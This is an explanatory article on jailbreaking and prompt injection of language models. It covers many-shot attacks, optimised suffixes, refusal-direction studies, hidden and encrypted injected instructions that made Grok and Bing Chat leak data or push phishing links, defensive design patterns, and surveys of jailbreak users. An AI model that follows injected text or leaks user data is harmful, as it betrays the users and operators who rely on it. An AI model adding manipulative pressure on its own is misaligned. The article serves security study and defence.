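Many-shot jailbreaking places the real request after a long run of invented exchanges. It became practical when vendors enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens in early 2023 to a million or more in some models a year later. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports that in tests of harmful requests on Claude 2.0, five exchanges had no effect, while 256 worked consistently.

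The effect grew along a predictable curve. If *n* is the number of examples, then on average

$$-\log P(\text{harmful answer}) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is large when a harmful answer is unlikely and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes certain. *C* sets how resistant the model is at the start, *α* sets how quickly that resistance falls as examples are added, and *K* sets a floor that more examples can't get below. This is called a power law because *n* is raised to a fixed power.

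Whether a defence changes *C* or *α* matters a great deal. Ignoring *K*, the number of examples needed to bring the left side down to some level *L* is (*C*/*L*)^(1/*α*). If *α* is 0.5 and extra safety training doubles *C*, the attacker needs four times as many examples. This makes the attack harder but does not prevent it if the context window is long enough. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised *C* and left *α* almost unchanged. Training models specifically on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples had the same effect.

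"Many-shot Jailbreaking" suggests that its attack, which fills a prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests, may rely on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. As examples were added, performance on harmless tasks improved along the same kind of curve as the attack's success. Larger models, which tend to learn faster from examples, were also easier to jailbreak this way. In Wei and colleagues' terms, continuing the pattern competes with refusing. A gap in the training data explains the attack less well, because training on examples of the attack didn't flatten the curve. If the jailbreak uses the same mechanism as useful in-context learning, removing it may also damage that learning.

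*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer open-weight model. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 and again found that success rose with the number of harmful examples. It also rose with their share of all the examples, and harmless ones pulled the other way. The paper explains this as accumulating evidence about what kind of text the model is producing. In a simplified version,

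$$\frac{P(\text{comply}\mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{refuse}\mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{comply})}{P(\text{refuse})}\times r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n$$

where each *r* says how strongly one example favours compliance. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and every example doubles them, ten examples bring them to about even. Training that lowers the starting odds to 1 in a million only raises the number to twenty. Real examples overlap, so later ones presumably add less than this, which would fit the slower improvement of a power law.

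Changing the prompt before it reaches the model has done better than retraining. Anil and colleagues cut one attack's success rate from 61% to 2% by putting a warning before and after the user's text, but they did not measure how much this impaired ordinary use. Placing examples of refusals at the beginning reduced the success rate only to 54%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) instead adds a single safe example at the end, and reports a substantial reduction with little loss of usefulness. Position may matter here, as in Crescendo, because recent text carries extra weight.

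### Machine-optimised suffixes

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, had a program search for a string of characters to add after a harmful request. Call the request *x*, the added suffix *s*, and the first few words of a compliant answer *y*\*, made up of *H* tokens. The program looks for

$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s}\; p(y^{*}\mid x, s) = \arg\max_{s}\; \prod_{i=1}^{H} p\big(y^{*}_i \mid x, s, y^{*}_1,\dots,y^{*}_{i-1}\big)$$

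The formula selects the suffix that makes a compliant opening most probable. It contains nothing about the harmful content itself. Zou and colleagues relied on the model to supply that, because a model that starts an answer by agreeing usually goes on to do what it agreed to. Wei and colleagues had exploited the same competition between continuing and refusing by asking for a cheerful opening, whereas Zou and colleagues used a program's search instead of an instruction. Mismatched generalisation also helps, since vendors had mostly trained models against tricks that people would think of.

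To find one suffix that works for many requests, the program adds up its objective over a set of requests and, if desired, over several models. The search needs access to a model's internal calculations, but a suffix found on open models sometimes also works on a closed one such as GPT-4, which researchers call transfer.

Zou and colleagues developed suffixes on small open models and tested them on 388 new requests. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of the requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% of those to GPT-4 and 2.1% of those to Claude 2. The suffixes may have worked better on the GPT models partly because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Attacks on image classifiers also transfer better between a model and models trained to imitate it. Optimising the suffixes past a certain point made them less transferable, which suggests they were becoming too specialised. These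 figures are from 2023, and Zou and colleagues warned the vendors before publishing and expected their published examples to stop working.

### What happens inside the model

Several of these attacks seem to exploit the same internal weakness. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) summarises a study by Arditi and colleagues of 13 open-weight chat models, which compared the models' average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gave a "refusal direction". Strengthening activity along this direction made models refuse harmless requests, and removing that activity stopped them refusing harmful ones. Optimised suffixes suppressed the same signal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other kinds of attack suppress overlapping mechanisms, and describes this as a single point of failure.

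A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied attacks in which the user writes the start of the model's answer. Some developer interfaces and all open-weight models allow this. When the supplied opening turned a refusal into compliance, a probe of the model's activity still detected harm about as strongly as before. Inserting the internal state that normally accompanies a refusal brought refusals back to 74%. Kwon also disabled the mechanism that carries the opening's influence. Harmful continuations then fell from 64% to 25% even in a model with no safety training, so this influence seems to come from ordinary text prediction. This closely fits Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives.

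*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) similarly describes some components of a model as favouring continuation and others as favouring refusal. Adjusting the strength of these components can change whether the model refuses. The weakness has also persisted beyond the models of 2023. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found it in a leading open-weight model, as reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*.

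### Models that reason before answering

An ordinary chat model has to choose between refusing and complying by the first words of its answer. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, which gives it more room to reconsider. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 1,946 prompts to four open-weight reasoning models, generating several chains of thought for each prompt and several answers from each chain. Answers to the same prompt were much more consistent in refusing or complying when they came from the same chain, so the reasoning influences whether the model refuses.

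A model that reasons before answering may still settle on compliance or refusal almost immediately. In a small model trained on the outputs of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 out of 1. The outcome was determined more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety policies. The prompts in these comparisons were chosen because their outcomes varied a lot, so most requests are probably less sensitive. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that removing the refusal direction worked less reliably on reasoning models and typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models seems more closely tied to their other abilities, which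 makes it harder to remove without weakening those abilities.

Long reasoning can weaken a model's refusals. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) finds that in several reasoning models, an internal signal that predicts refusal drops sharply at the end of the chain of thought, just before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that long stretches of harmless reasoning can also dilute the signal. Yet in Cisco's tests, switching on reasoning roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Whether reasoning helps probably depends on whether the vendor has trained the model to use it to check requests.

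### Can vendors fix this?

Researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks come from flaws in current training or from a limit on any system that has to judge intent from text. The best argument for a fixable flaw is that models often detect the harm but fail to refuse, and vendors can strengthen the step from detection to refusal without anticipating every trick. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* proposes spreading refusal over several independent pathways, so that an attack that suppresses one leaves the others working. Lu and colleagues' successful method for holding a model to its usual character also suggests that there is room for general improvements.

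Blocking attacks one by one has not worked well. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but it also refused a harmless request in the same format. For each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other attack still worked. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data won't solve this. A common training method penalises a model for moving too far from its original text predictions, which builds in some competition between objectives. Their criticism applies to current methods, and they suggest that teaching human values from the start of training might help.

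Refusals may also have a deeper limit, because honest and dishonest people can write the same words. Suppose 10,000 people ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and one of them wants to hurt somebody. A model that sees only the question must answer all of them or none. Asking for a reason doesn't help much, because that person can copy whatever explanation the others would give. Refusing more often has drawbacks too. Guillaud (2026), in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l'IA »*, warns that systems which become better at refusing harm will also become better at stifling ideas, and raises the possibility that models will restrict each user according to that user's presumed intentions.

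Anil and colleagues cite a mathematical version of this argument by Wolf and colleagues, who assume that a model weighs the evidence in its context as in the formula for many-shot attacks above. Under that assumption, some sufficiently long prompt can bring out any behaviour the model is capable of. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without eliminating it only makes the necessary prompt longer.

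Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no filter much faster than the model it protects can work for every possible model. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, are as hard as cryptographers believe. An attacker hides a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle and makes the whole prompt look like an innocent one. The model does enough computation to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. The filter does not, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one and can't block such prompts without also blocking innocent ones.

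Neither result shows how easy it is to jailbreak a real product. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, and their theorem does not rule out safeguards inside the model. They conclude that judgement must be part of the model, which is close to what Wei and colleagues mean by safety-capability parity. Wolf and colleagues prove only that a jailbreak prompt exists, and that prompt might be longer than the context window or very hard to find.

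The argument about intent is harder to answer, but it applies to some requests more than others. A vendor can withhold instructions for making a nerve agent from everyone, so a safeguard only has to recognise the content, however the request is worded. Better training and filters could plausibly make such jailbreaks rare and difficult. But for questions like the one about cleaning products, where the answer protects most of the people who ask, training cannot teach a model to identify from the text alone a user who intends to poison someone.

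## How does prompt injection take over an application?

An injected instruction may be one that no safeguard would block, because it would be harmless if it came from the user. For example, a stranger may steal information by injecting an instruction to send an email, which is something users ordinarily ask for.

### From a web page to an action

Suppose a user asks an assistant that can browse and send email to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes. The application works roughly like this:

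1. It gives the model the operator's system prompt, a description of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model writes a request to fetch the page, in a format that the application's software recognises. The software fetches the page and adds its text to the sequence.
3. The model predicts what should come next. If the page contains only gardening advice, this will probably be a summary. If the page's owner has added a sentence instructing AI assistants to email them the user's address, it may be a request to send that email.
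4. The software checks that the request is in the right format and carries it out.

The software does not check who wrote the text that led to the request. A direct injection works the same way, except that the user types the rogue instruction, so the application doesn't have to fetch it.

Vendors can't solve prompt injection by training models to ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want the model to follow those instructions. For example, a user might ask an assistant to fill in a form according to the notes on the form's second page. As Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, these models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language.

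### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in that both exploit an application that treats data as a command. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had dealt with the risk. Safer defaults came only after a decade of data leaks, and such attacks are now rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

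Parameterised queries protect against SQL injection, but language models have no equivalent. Developers can only make a model less likely to follow injected instructions. Blocking known attack phrases doesn't help much, because an attacker can always reword the attack.

David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a term in computer security for a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. A caretaker who unlocks flats for anyone with a convincing story has the same weakness. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually fix this by adding a check on who is making the request. But David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because it has only the text it is given to go on.

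Developers should therefore assume that some injections will succeed and work out what damage would follow. If a model can call tools, the worst case David C describes is that an attacker could do anything possible with direct access to those tools. If the operator can't tolerate that risk, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

### The first demonstrations

In November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro published early measurements of direct injection. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications and added messages telling GPT-3 to print a phrase the attacker chose. The newest version they tested, text-davinci-002, printed a hostile phrase in up to 58.6% of attempts and a harmless one in 70.0%. The previous version printed the hostile phrase in 30.5% of attempts and the smallest model in 13.8%. The weaker models were probably safer only because they were worse at following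 instructions, including an attacker's. Attempts to make text-davinci-002 disclose its instructions worked up to 23.6% of the time.

Three months later, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that the attacker can be someone other than the user. They tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page the user had open in the Edge browser. The researchers put instructions in parts of a page that the browser doesn't display, and used their own pages so that nobody else would come across the instructions. They also built GPT-4 applications that could search, read and send email, and keep notes. These applications used invented content and weren't connected to real systems.

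Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak prompt, but it followed such prompts when they came from a web page. In most cases, the injected instructions stayed in force for the rest of the conversation. These demonstrations showed what was possible, but not how often such attacks would work. An attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, was much less effective inside larger programs.

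### From a changed answer to an unwanted action

An injection can change an application's answers even if the application is only permitted to read outside text. *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) describes a harmless case involving Grok 3, an xAI chatbot that searched posts on X when answering. Posts containing a made-up keyword caused it to reply with a haiku whenever a user mentioned that keyword. Greshake and colleagues made Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly and slant its political answers.

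A changed answer can do harm if the reader acts on it. In another of their tests, Bing Chat told the user they had won a gift card and urged them to follow a link before the offer ran out. The researchers' instructions had not specified how to persuade the user, so the model added the time pressure itself. The chatbot had no access to the user's accounts, but a user who trusted the message could have handed over their password.

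Getting a chatbot to disclose its system prompt doesn't require any tools either, and the attacker can be one of its users. The Decoder reported that in September 2022 a Twitter bot called remoteli.io revealed its instructions, which were to respond positively to tweets about remote work. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the better-known example of Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Bing Chat to disclose its instructions by asking what was written at the beginning of the document.

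Disclosure of the system prompt may embarrass the operator, reveal business rules or help an attacker plan a more harmful attack. This is more serious if the prompt contains personal information. Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* reports that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. An instruction to keep the prompt secret is also just text in the sequence, so an operator should probably assume that a determined user can read the whole prompt.

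An attacker can steal private data through an agent only if the agent has access to the data, reads text that the attacker can influence, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Opening a web address, or displaying an image stored at one, can be enough to send information out, because the address itself can carry data to whoever runs the server. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork (*30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*). The agent could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval, and when the user opened one, images in it could leak data to an outsider.

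An injection can make an agent take an unwanted action only if the agent reads untrusted text and has a tool that changes something, such as one that deletes files or sends email. The agent doesn't need access to anything private. In one of Greshake and colleagues' mock applications, an assistant read an email containing an injection, looked up the user's contacts and sent the injection to them. If the contacts had used similar assistants, it could have spread like a computer worm. In another test, the injection made the assistant save part of the attack in its notes. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read those notes, which restarted the attack. The injection only made it talk like a pirate, but a more harmful instruction could have persisted in the same way.

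### The Grok case of August 2026

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft*, which the security company published on 20 August 2026, demonstrates data theft from Grok's web version. A user asked Grok to summarise an ordinary-looking web page that contained encrypted instructions and everything needed to decrypt them. A filter that checks incoming text for suspicious instructions couldn't read them, because it doesn't run code. Grok could run code, so it decrypted the instructions and followed them. It then opened a web address containing the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and the messages they had typed in that conversation. The user saw no warning and didn't have to click on anything.

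Grok had all three of the permissions in Willison's account. Adversa AI also argues that decryption made the instructions more persuasive, because they arrived as the output of code Grok had just run rather than as text from a stranger's page. This is plausible, given the earlier finding that the role a model assigns to a passage depends partly on the passage's style and setting. However, Adversa AI did not show that strong encryption was necessary, and it acknowledges that a simpler code might also get past a particular filter. Greshake and colleagues had already described the basic idea in 2023, warning that a model could run a program that output the injected instructions, which would let encrypted ones through.

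Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not reply to further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) found Grok leaking data the next day. Adversa AI withheld the attack text when it published. RBC-Ukraine's *Grok может слить хакерам ваши чаты* (2026) adds that SpaceX, which owns xAI, declined to comment. According to Willison, xAI had closed all earlier reports from researchers of data leaks from Grok as "Informational".

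Adversa AI tried a similar technique on Google's Gemini by typing the prompt in directly. Gemini produced material it would normally refuse to write and disclosed its system instructions, including an instruction not to disclose them. But RBC-Ukraine reports that the researchers couldn't steal data this way, because Gemini's code tool has no direct access to outside websites. Adversa AI did not report the attack to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. The success rate against Gemini had fallen sharply by August, and the researchers couldn't determine why.

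That same week, researchers showed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could leak a password from a user's inbox. Microsoft patched the flaw, according to Punto Informatico's *Grok svela dati personali con la generazione dei riassunti*. Willison wrote in 2025 that vendors had promptly fixed almost all the examples of such data theft he had collected, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. The model could still be susceptible to another injection after such a fix.

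### Separating trusted from untrusted text

The role tags that vendors already use reduce the risk with almost no loss of usefulness. Keeping a web page's markup can also help. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found that models followed planted instructions less often when they received a web page with its structure intact than when they received plain text. With a filter in place, the attacker has to get past both the filter and the model. None of these methods guarantees that an injection will fail.

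In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose stricter separation. They argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to some degree, each of which makes the agent less flexible.

| Design | How it works | What it costs or leaves open |
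|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | It can't do anything off the list or use what an action finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | It can't change the plan in response to what it reads, and an injection can still alter the content of a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Most of the detail is lost, and a document can still earn itself the wrong answer |
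| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees outside text, while another reads it but has no tools | The model in charge can't base its decisions on what the text means |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task before any outside text arrives | The program must anticipate every case, and an injection can still alter content |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The reply can't draw on details of the message that the application didn't keep |

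Willison first proposed the dual LLM design, in which one model directs the work and another processes untrusted text. If a user wants to send a receipt to the email address in a supplier's letter, the first model has the second extract the address. Ordinary software stores the result under a label, and the first model requests an email to that label without receiving the address. The software fills in the address when it sends the email. An instruction hidden in the letter could produce the wrong address, but it couldn't start a search of the user's files, because the model that can search never receives the letter.

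The same user might say, "Do whatever this letter asks." The model in charge can't plan that task without knowing what the letter says, so this design rules out much of what people want from a general assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. A narrow application loses much less. For example, a customer-service chatbot that only has to link people to their last order or their password settings can work from a fixed list of actions.

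### Limiting permissions

An operator can also let the model read anything but limit what it can do afterwards. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of a conversation between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the operator would allow the stranger to do. This would stop many attacks, but it would also stop the assistant from checking the user's calendar to answer a stranger's request for a meeting.

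Removing any one permission from the trifecta is enough to prevent data theft. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that the company began rolling out to personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests. An injection can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the setting reduces functionality and is meant for people at elevated risk. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined data thief.

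Limits like these work only if the developer has found every way for data to leave. Anthropic's Claude could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. This was meant to stop an attacker from having Claude build an address out of private data. But the researcher Ayush Paul used Claude's choice of links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap in 2026 by removing Claude's ability to follow links from those pages, so users lost a convenient way to have it explore a website.

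### Asking the user first

An agent that asks for approval before a risky action keeps more of its abilities, because the user can still say yes. But the requests interrupt people, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions. A study that Anthropic published in August 2026 supports this concern. Its 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked for permission as it worked, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the usual requests. According to Willison, only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Approval was a weak safeguard in this setting, though the testers may have been less careful than people protecting their own files.

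Anthropic has since made an automated check the default for most users of Claude Code, its coding agent. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier examines each tool request and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns to manual approval. The automated check interrupts users less often, but the agent may have to take extra steps or stop when the classifier blocks something the user wanted. In Anthropic's study, the check would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

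Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the check against prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts on three Claude models succeeded. These attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on the automated check that succeeded about 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). Willison considers automated checks better than constant requests for approval, but he would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

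## Who writes jailbreak prompts, and how many people try them?

Hobbyists wrote many of the best-known jailbreak prompts and posted them online for others to copy. Researchers can count these posts, but the count leaves out people who copy a prompt or write their own without posting it. To estimate how many people try jailbreaks, researchers have also surveyed chatbot users and searched large collections of real conversations.

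### The people who share prompts

Shen and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of jailbreak prompts in the wild. They collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreak prompts, mostly from tags such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass" that the sites' users had added.

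The jailbreak prompts came from 803 accounts, and 632 (79%) posted only one. Shen and colleagues infer that most of the people sharing them were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept posting jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

Far more people were interested in jailbreaks than posted them. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, but only 183 accounts there (1.4%) posted a prompt included in the collection. The other members may have copied prompts, discussed them or only read them.

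Until August 2023, at least 62% of each month's jailbreak prompts came from Reddit and Discord, and in some months all of them did. From September, more than 75% came from websites. On sites such as FlowGPT, people had begun to offer jailbreak prompts packaged with a model as ready-made services. This presumably made jailbreaks easier for people who would never have joined a forum about them.

Some people on Discord asked others not to repost their prompts publicly, because they wanted to avoid detection. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Shen and colleagues found the Discord servers they studied through a public directory, so they would have missed any group that was more careful about secrecy.

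Shen and colleagues also sorted the prompts into 131 groups with similar wording, which they call "communities". They measured how many single-character edits it would take to turn one prompt into another, linked the prompts that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find groups of linked prompts. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in one of these small groups over 42 days. The larger groups involved an average of 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. The earliest large group consisted of the original DAN prompt and its close variants. It first appeared on 8 January 2023 and stopped spreading after October. The researchers suggest that people keep copying and altering prompts that work and soon abandon the rest.

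### How well the shared prompts worked

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters on six models. They asked 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted at the time. They asked each question five times with every prompt, and also asked the questions without a jailbreak prompt. The table shows how often each model gave the forbidden answer.

| Model | Question asked plainly | Average jailbreak prompt | Most effective jailbreak prompt |
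|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The rates for plain questions are high because the topics included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which the models usually helped with. Jailbreak prompts made much more difference on topics where the models did refuse. Without a jailbreak prompt, GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of questions about illegal activity. It answered 51.7% with an average jailbreak prompt and 100% with the best one. On political lobbying, the average jailbreak prompt lowered the rate from 96.7% to 89.6%. Some prompts were unsuited to the question. For example, one gave the model a sexual persona, and the model declined to write campaign emails because they weren't part of that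 role.

Less widely shared prompts could work too. Shen and colleagues also tried 129 prompts from the smaller clusters on GPT-3.5, and these succeeded 64.4% of the time on average. Sixteen succeeded more than 95% of the time. A vendor that blocked only the most widely shared prompts would therefore have missed some very effective ones.

OpenAI blocked many of the shared prompts in its update of 6 November 2023. On GPT-3.5, the average success rate of prompts from the large clusters fell to 10.3%, from 68.5% in the March version and 67.1% in the June version. The new version still answered 41.6% of the forbidden questions when they came without a jailbreak prompt, so adding an old jailbreak prompt made an answer much less likely. The model refused to say what 1 + 1 was if the question came with one of the blocked prompts. This suggests that OpenAI had set up the system to recognise the jailbreak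 prompts, whatever question came with them.

This safeguard was easy to get around. Adding random typos to 10% of the words raised the success rate of the most effective prompt from 47.7% to 85.7%. The update would have stopped many people who pasted in a prompt unchanged, but not someone willing to alter it and try a few times.

### Why 9.3% is not a rate of use

Jailbreak prompts make up 9.3% of Shen and colleagues' collection, a share that depends on both the mix of sources and what they took from each. From r/ChatGPT, by far the largest of the three Reddit forums, they took 176 prompts, all of them jailbreak prompts because they had looked there only for posts with a jailbreak tag. Every prompt they collected from four other sources was also a jailbreak prompt. The share would be 5.7% without these five sources, or 40% without the two large general websites, FlowGPT and AIPRM.

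Even a complete count of shared prompts would not measure how often people use jailbreak prompts. People are probably more likely to share a jailbreak prompt than an ordinary request for a recipe or a cover letter, because a jailbreak prompt is harder to write and more useful to others. The count also gives a prompt that nobody copied the same weight as one that thousands of people used.

### Can beginners write them?

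Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, used social media and word of mouth to recruit 92 people who had used ChatGPT before, and asked them to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. The researchers classed the half who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10 as novices, and the rest as experts. The participants learned what a jailbreak prompt was but saw no examples. They could make as many attempts as they liked, and the researchers scored each response from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed story.

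Thirty-nine of the 46 novices began by simply asking for the story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and GPT-3.5 refused every time. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and these failed too. But many novices later succeeded with their own ideas. One approach was to claim that the story would protect somebody. A participant might say that they were in danger unless they produced a fake story, or that they needed an example to learn to recognise fake news. Everyone who tried this got at least one detailed story.

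Experts did better overall, and some novices never got past a refusal. Experts tended to imitate well-known jailbreaks, sometimes reusing names such as DAN, while the novices' prompts were more varied. Yu and colleagues suggest that the novices were less influenced by existing examples. Half the participants in each group could use ChatGPT to help write prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference to their best scores (p = 0.12). With only 46 people in each condition, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

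Software could make up for some of the novices' lack of skill. Yu and colleagues built a system in which one model repeatedly rewrote a prompt and another scored how harmful the result was. Given 766 of the participants' failed prompts, the system made 729 of them work.

These results show that people with little experience could often jailbreak GPT-3.5 when asked to. They don't show how many people would try without being asked, and 64% of the participants were aged 18 to 25. Fake news was also fairly easy to get. When Yu and colleagues tested 448 prompts from the internet on three models, requests for misinformation were among the most likely to get a detailed answer. Beginners might have had more trouble getting instructions for a serious crime, or anything forbidden from a newer model.

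Yu and colleagues also found that longer prompts were somewhat more successful, with a correlation of about 0.2. Shen and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.16, but tested only 55 prompts, too few to rule out chance. People who share jailbreak prompts seem to favour long ones. The jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times as many as the ordinary prompts.

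### A survey of British adults

The most direct way to find out how many people try jailbreaks is to ask them. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), Grosse and Ebert surveyed people in the UK in June and July 2024 through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in research. They first asked 3,270 adults how often they used chatbots. The sample closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and 1,166 (35.7%) used a chatbot at least once a week. They invited these weekly users to a longer survey and analysed 906 responses after removing careless or inconsistent answers.

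The researchers avoided the word "jailbreak", which many people wouldn't have recognised. They asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused a request and, if so, whether the person had ever tried to make it produce what it had refused. Of the 834 people whose answers they report, 483 had never had a refusal. Another 231 had tried to get past one, about half of them once and half several times. Those 231 were 25.5% of the full sample of 906, 27.7% of the 834, and about two thirds of the people who had met a refusal.

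To estimate the share of all adults, multiply by the 35.7% who were weekly users:

$$0.357 \times 0.255 \approx 0.091 \qquad\qquad 0.357 \times 0.277 \approx 0.099$$

About 9% to 10% of UK adults were weekly chatbot users who had tried at least once to get past a refusal. This assumes that weekly users who dropped out of the survey, or whose answers Grosse and Ebert removed, behaved like those who remained. If none of the missing users had ever tried, the figure would be 7%. The share of all adults who had tried could also be higher, because the survey didn't cover people who used chatbots less than once a week.

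The survey's definition is broad enough to include both somebody who pasted in a DAN prompt and somebody who asked the same question again more politely. One participant who had been trying to correct a misunderstanding wrote that they were "doing nothing wrong".

Another was writing a book with the chatbot's help and wanted a gory scene. The survey also covered attempts, whether or not they succeeded, over a person's whole experience with chatbots rather than in a particular month.

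Just over half of the 231 people chose each of the three main reasons: to explore what the chatbot could do (129 people), to have fun (121) and to get specific information (120). Of the 231, 103 gave more than one reason. Grosse and Ebert suggest that in most cases "exploring a new technology" may be a better description than jailbreaking. People with criminal aims would probably not have admitted to them in a survey, and "specific information" could mean anything from medical advice to instructions for making a weapon.

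About 32% of the men in the sample had tried to get past a refusal, compared with 16% of the women. People who rated themselves as better with chatbots were also more likely to have tried. Age made no significant difference. When Grosse and Ebert combined these characteristics in a statistical model, none of them reliably predicted who would try.

The results may be out of date, since Grosse and Ebert expected the number of regular users to keep rising, and the share who try to get past a refusal depends on how often chatbots refuse. Prolific's members choose to do online surveys for money, so they may be more comfortable with technology than other adults of the same age, gender and ethnicity.

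### Copied prompts in WildChat

Chat logs record what people typed, so they don't depend on memory or honesty. Vendors rarely publish theirs, but *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree to let the researchers collect and release their chats. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come from about 205,000 IP addresses, a rough count of users.

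Many of the jailbreak prompts in WildChat were exact copies of ones that had circulated online. Zhao and colleagues counted the seven most prominent:

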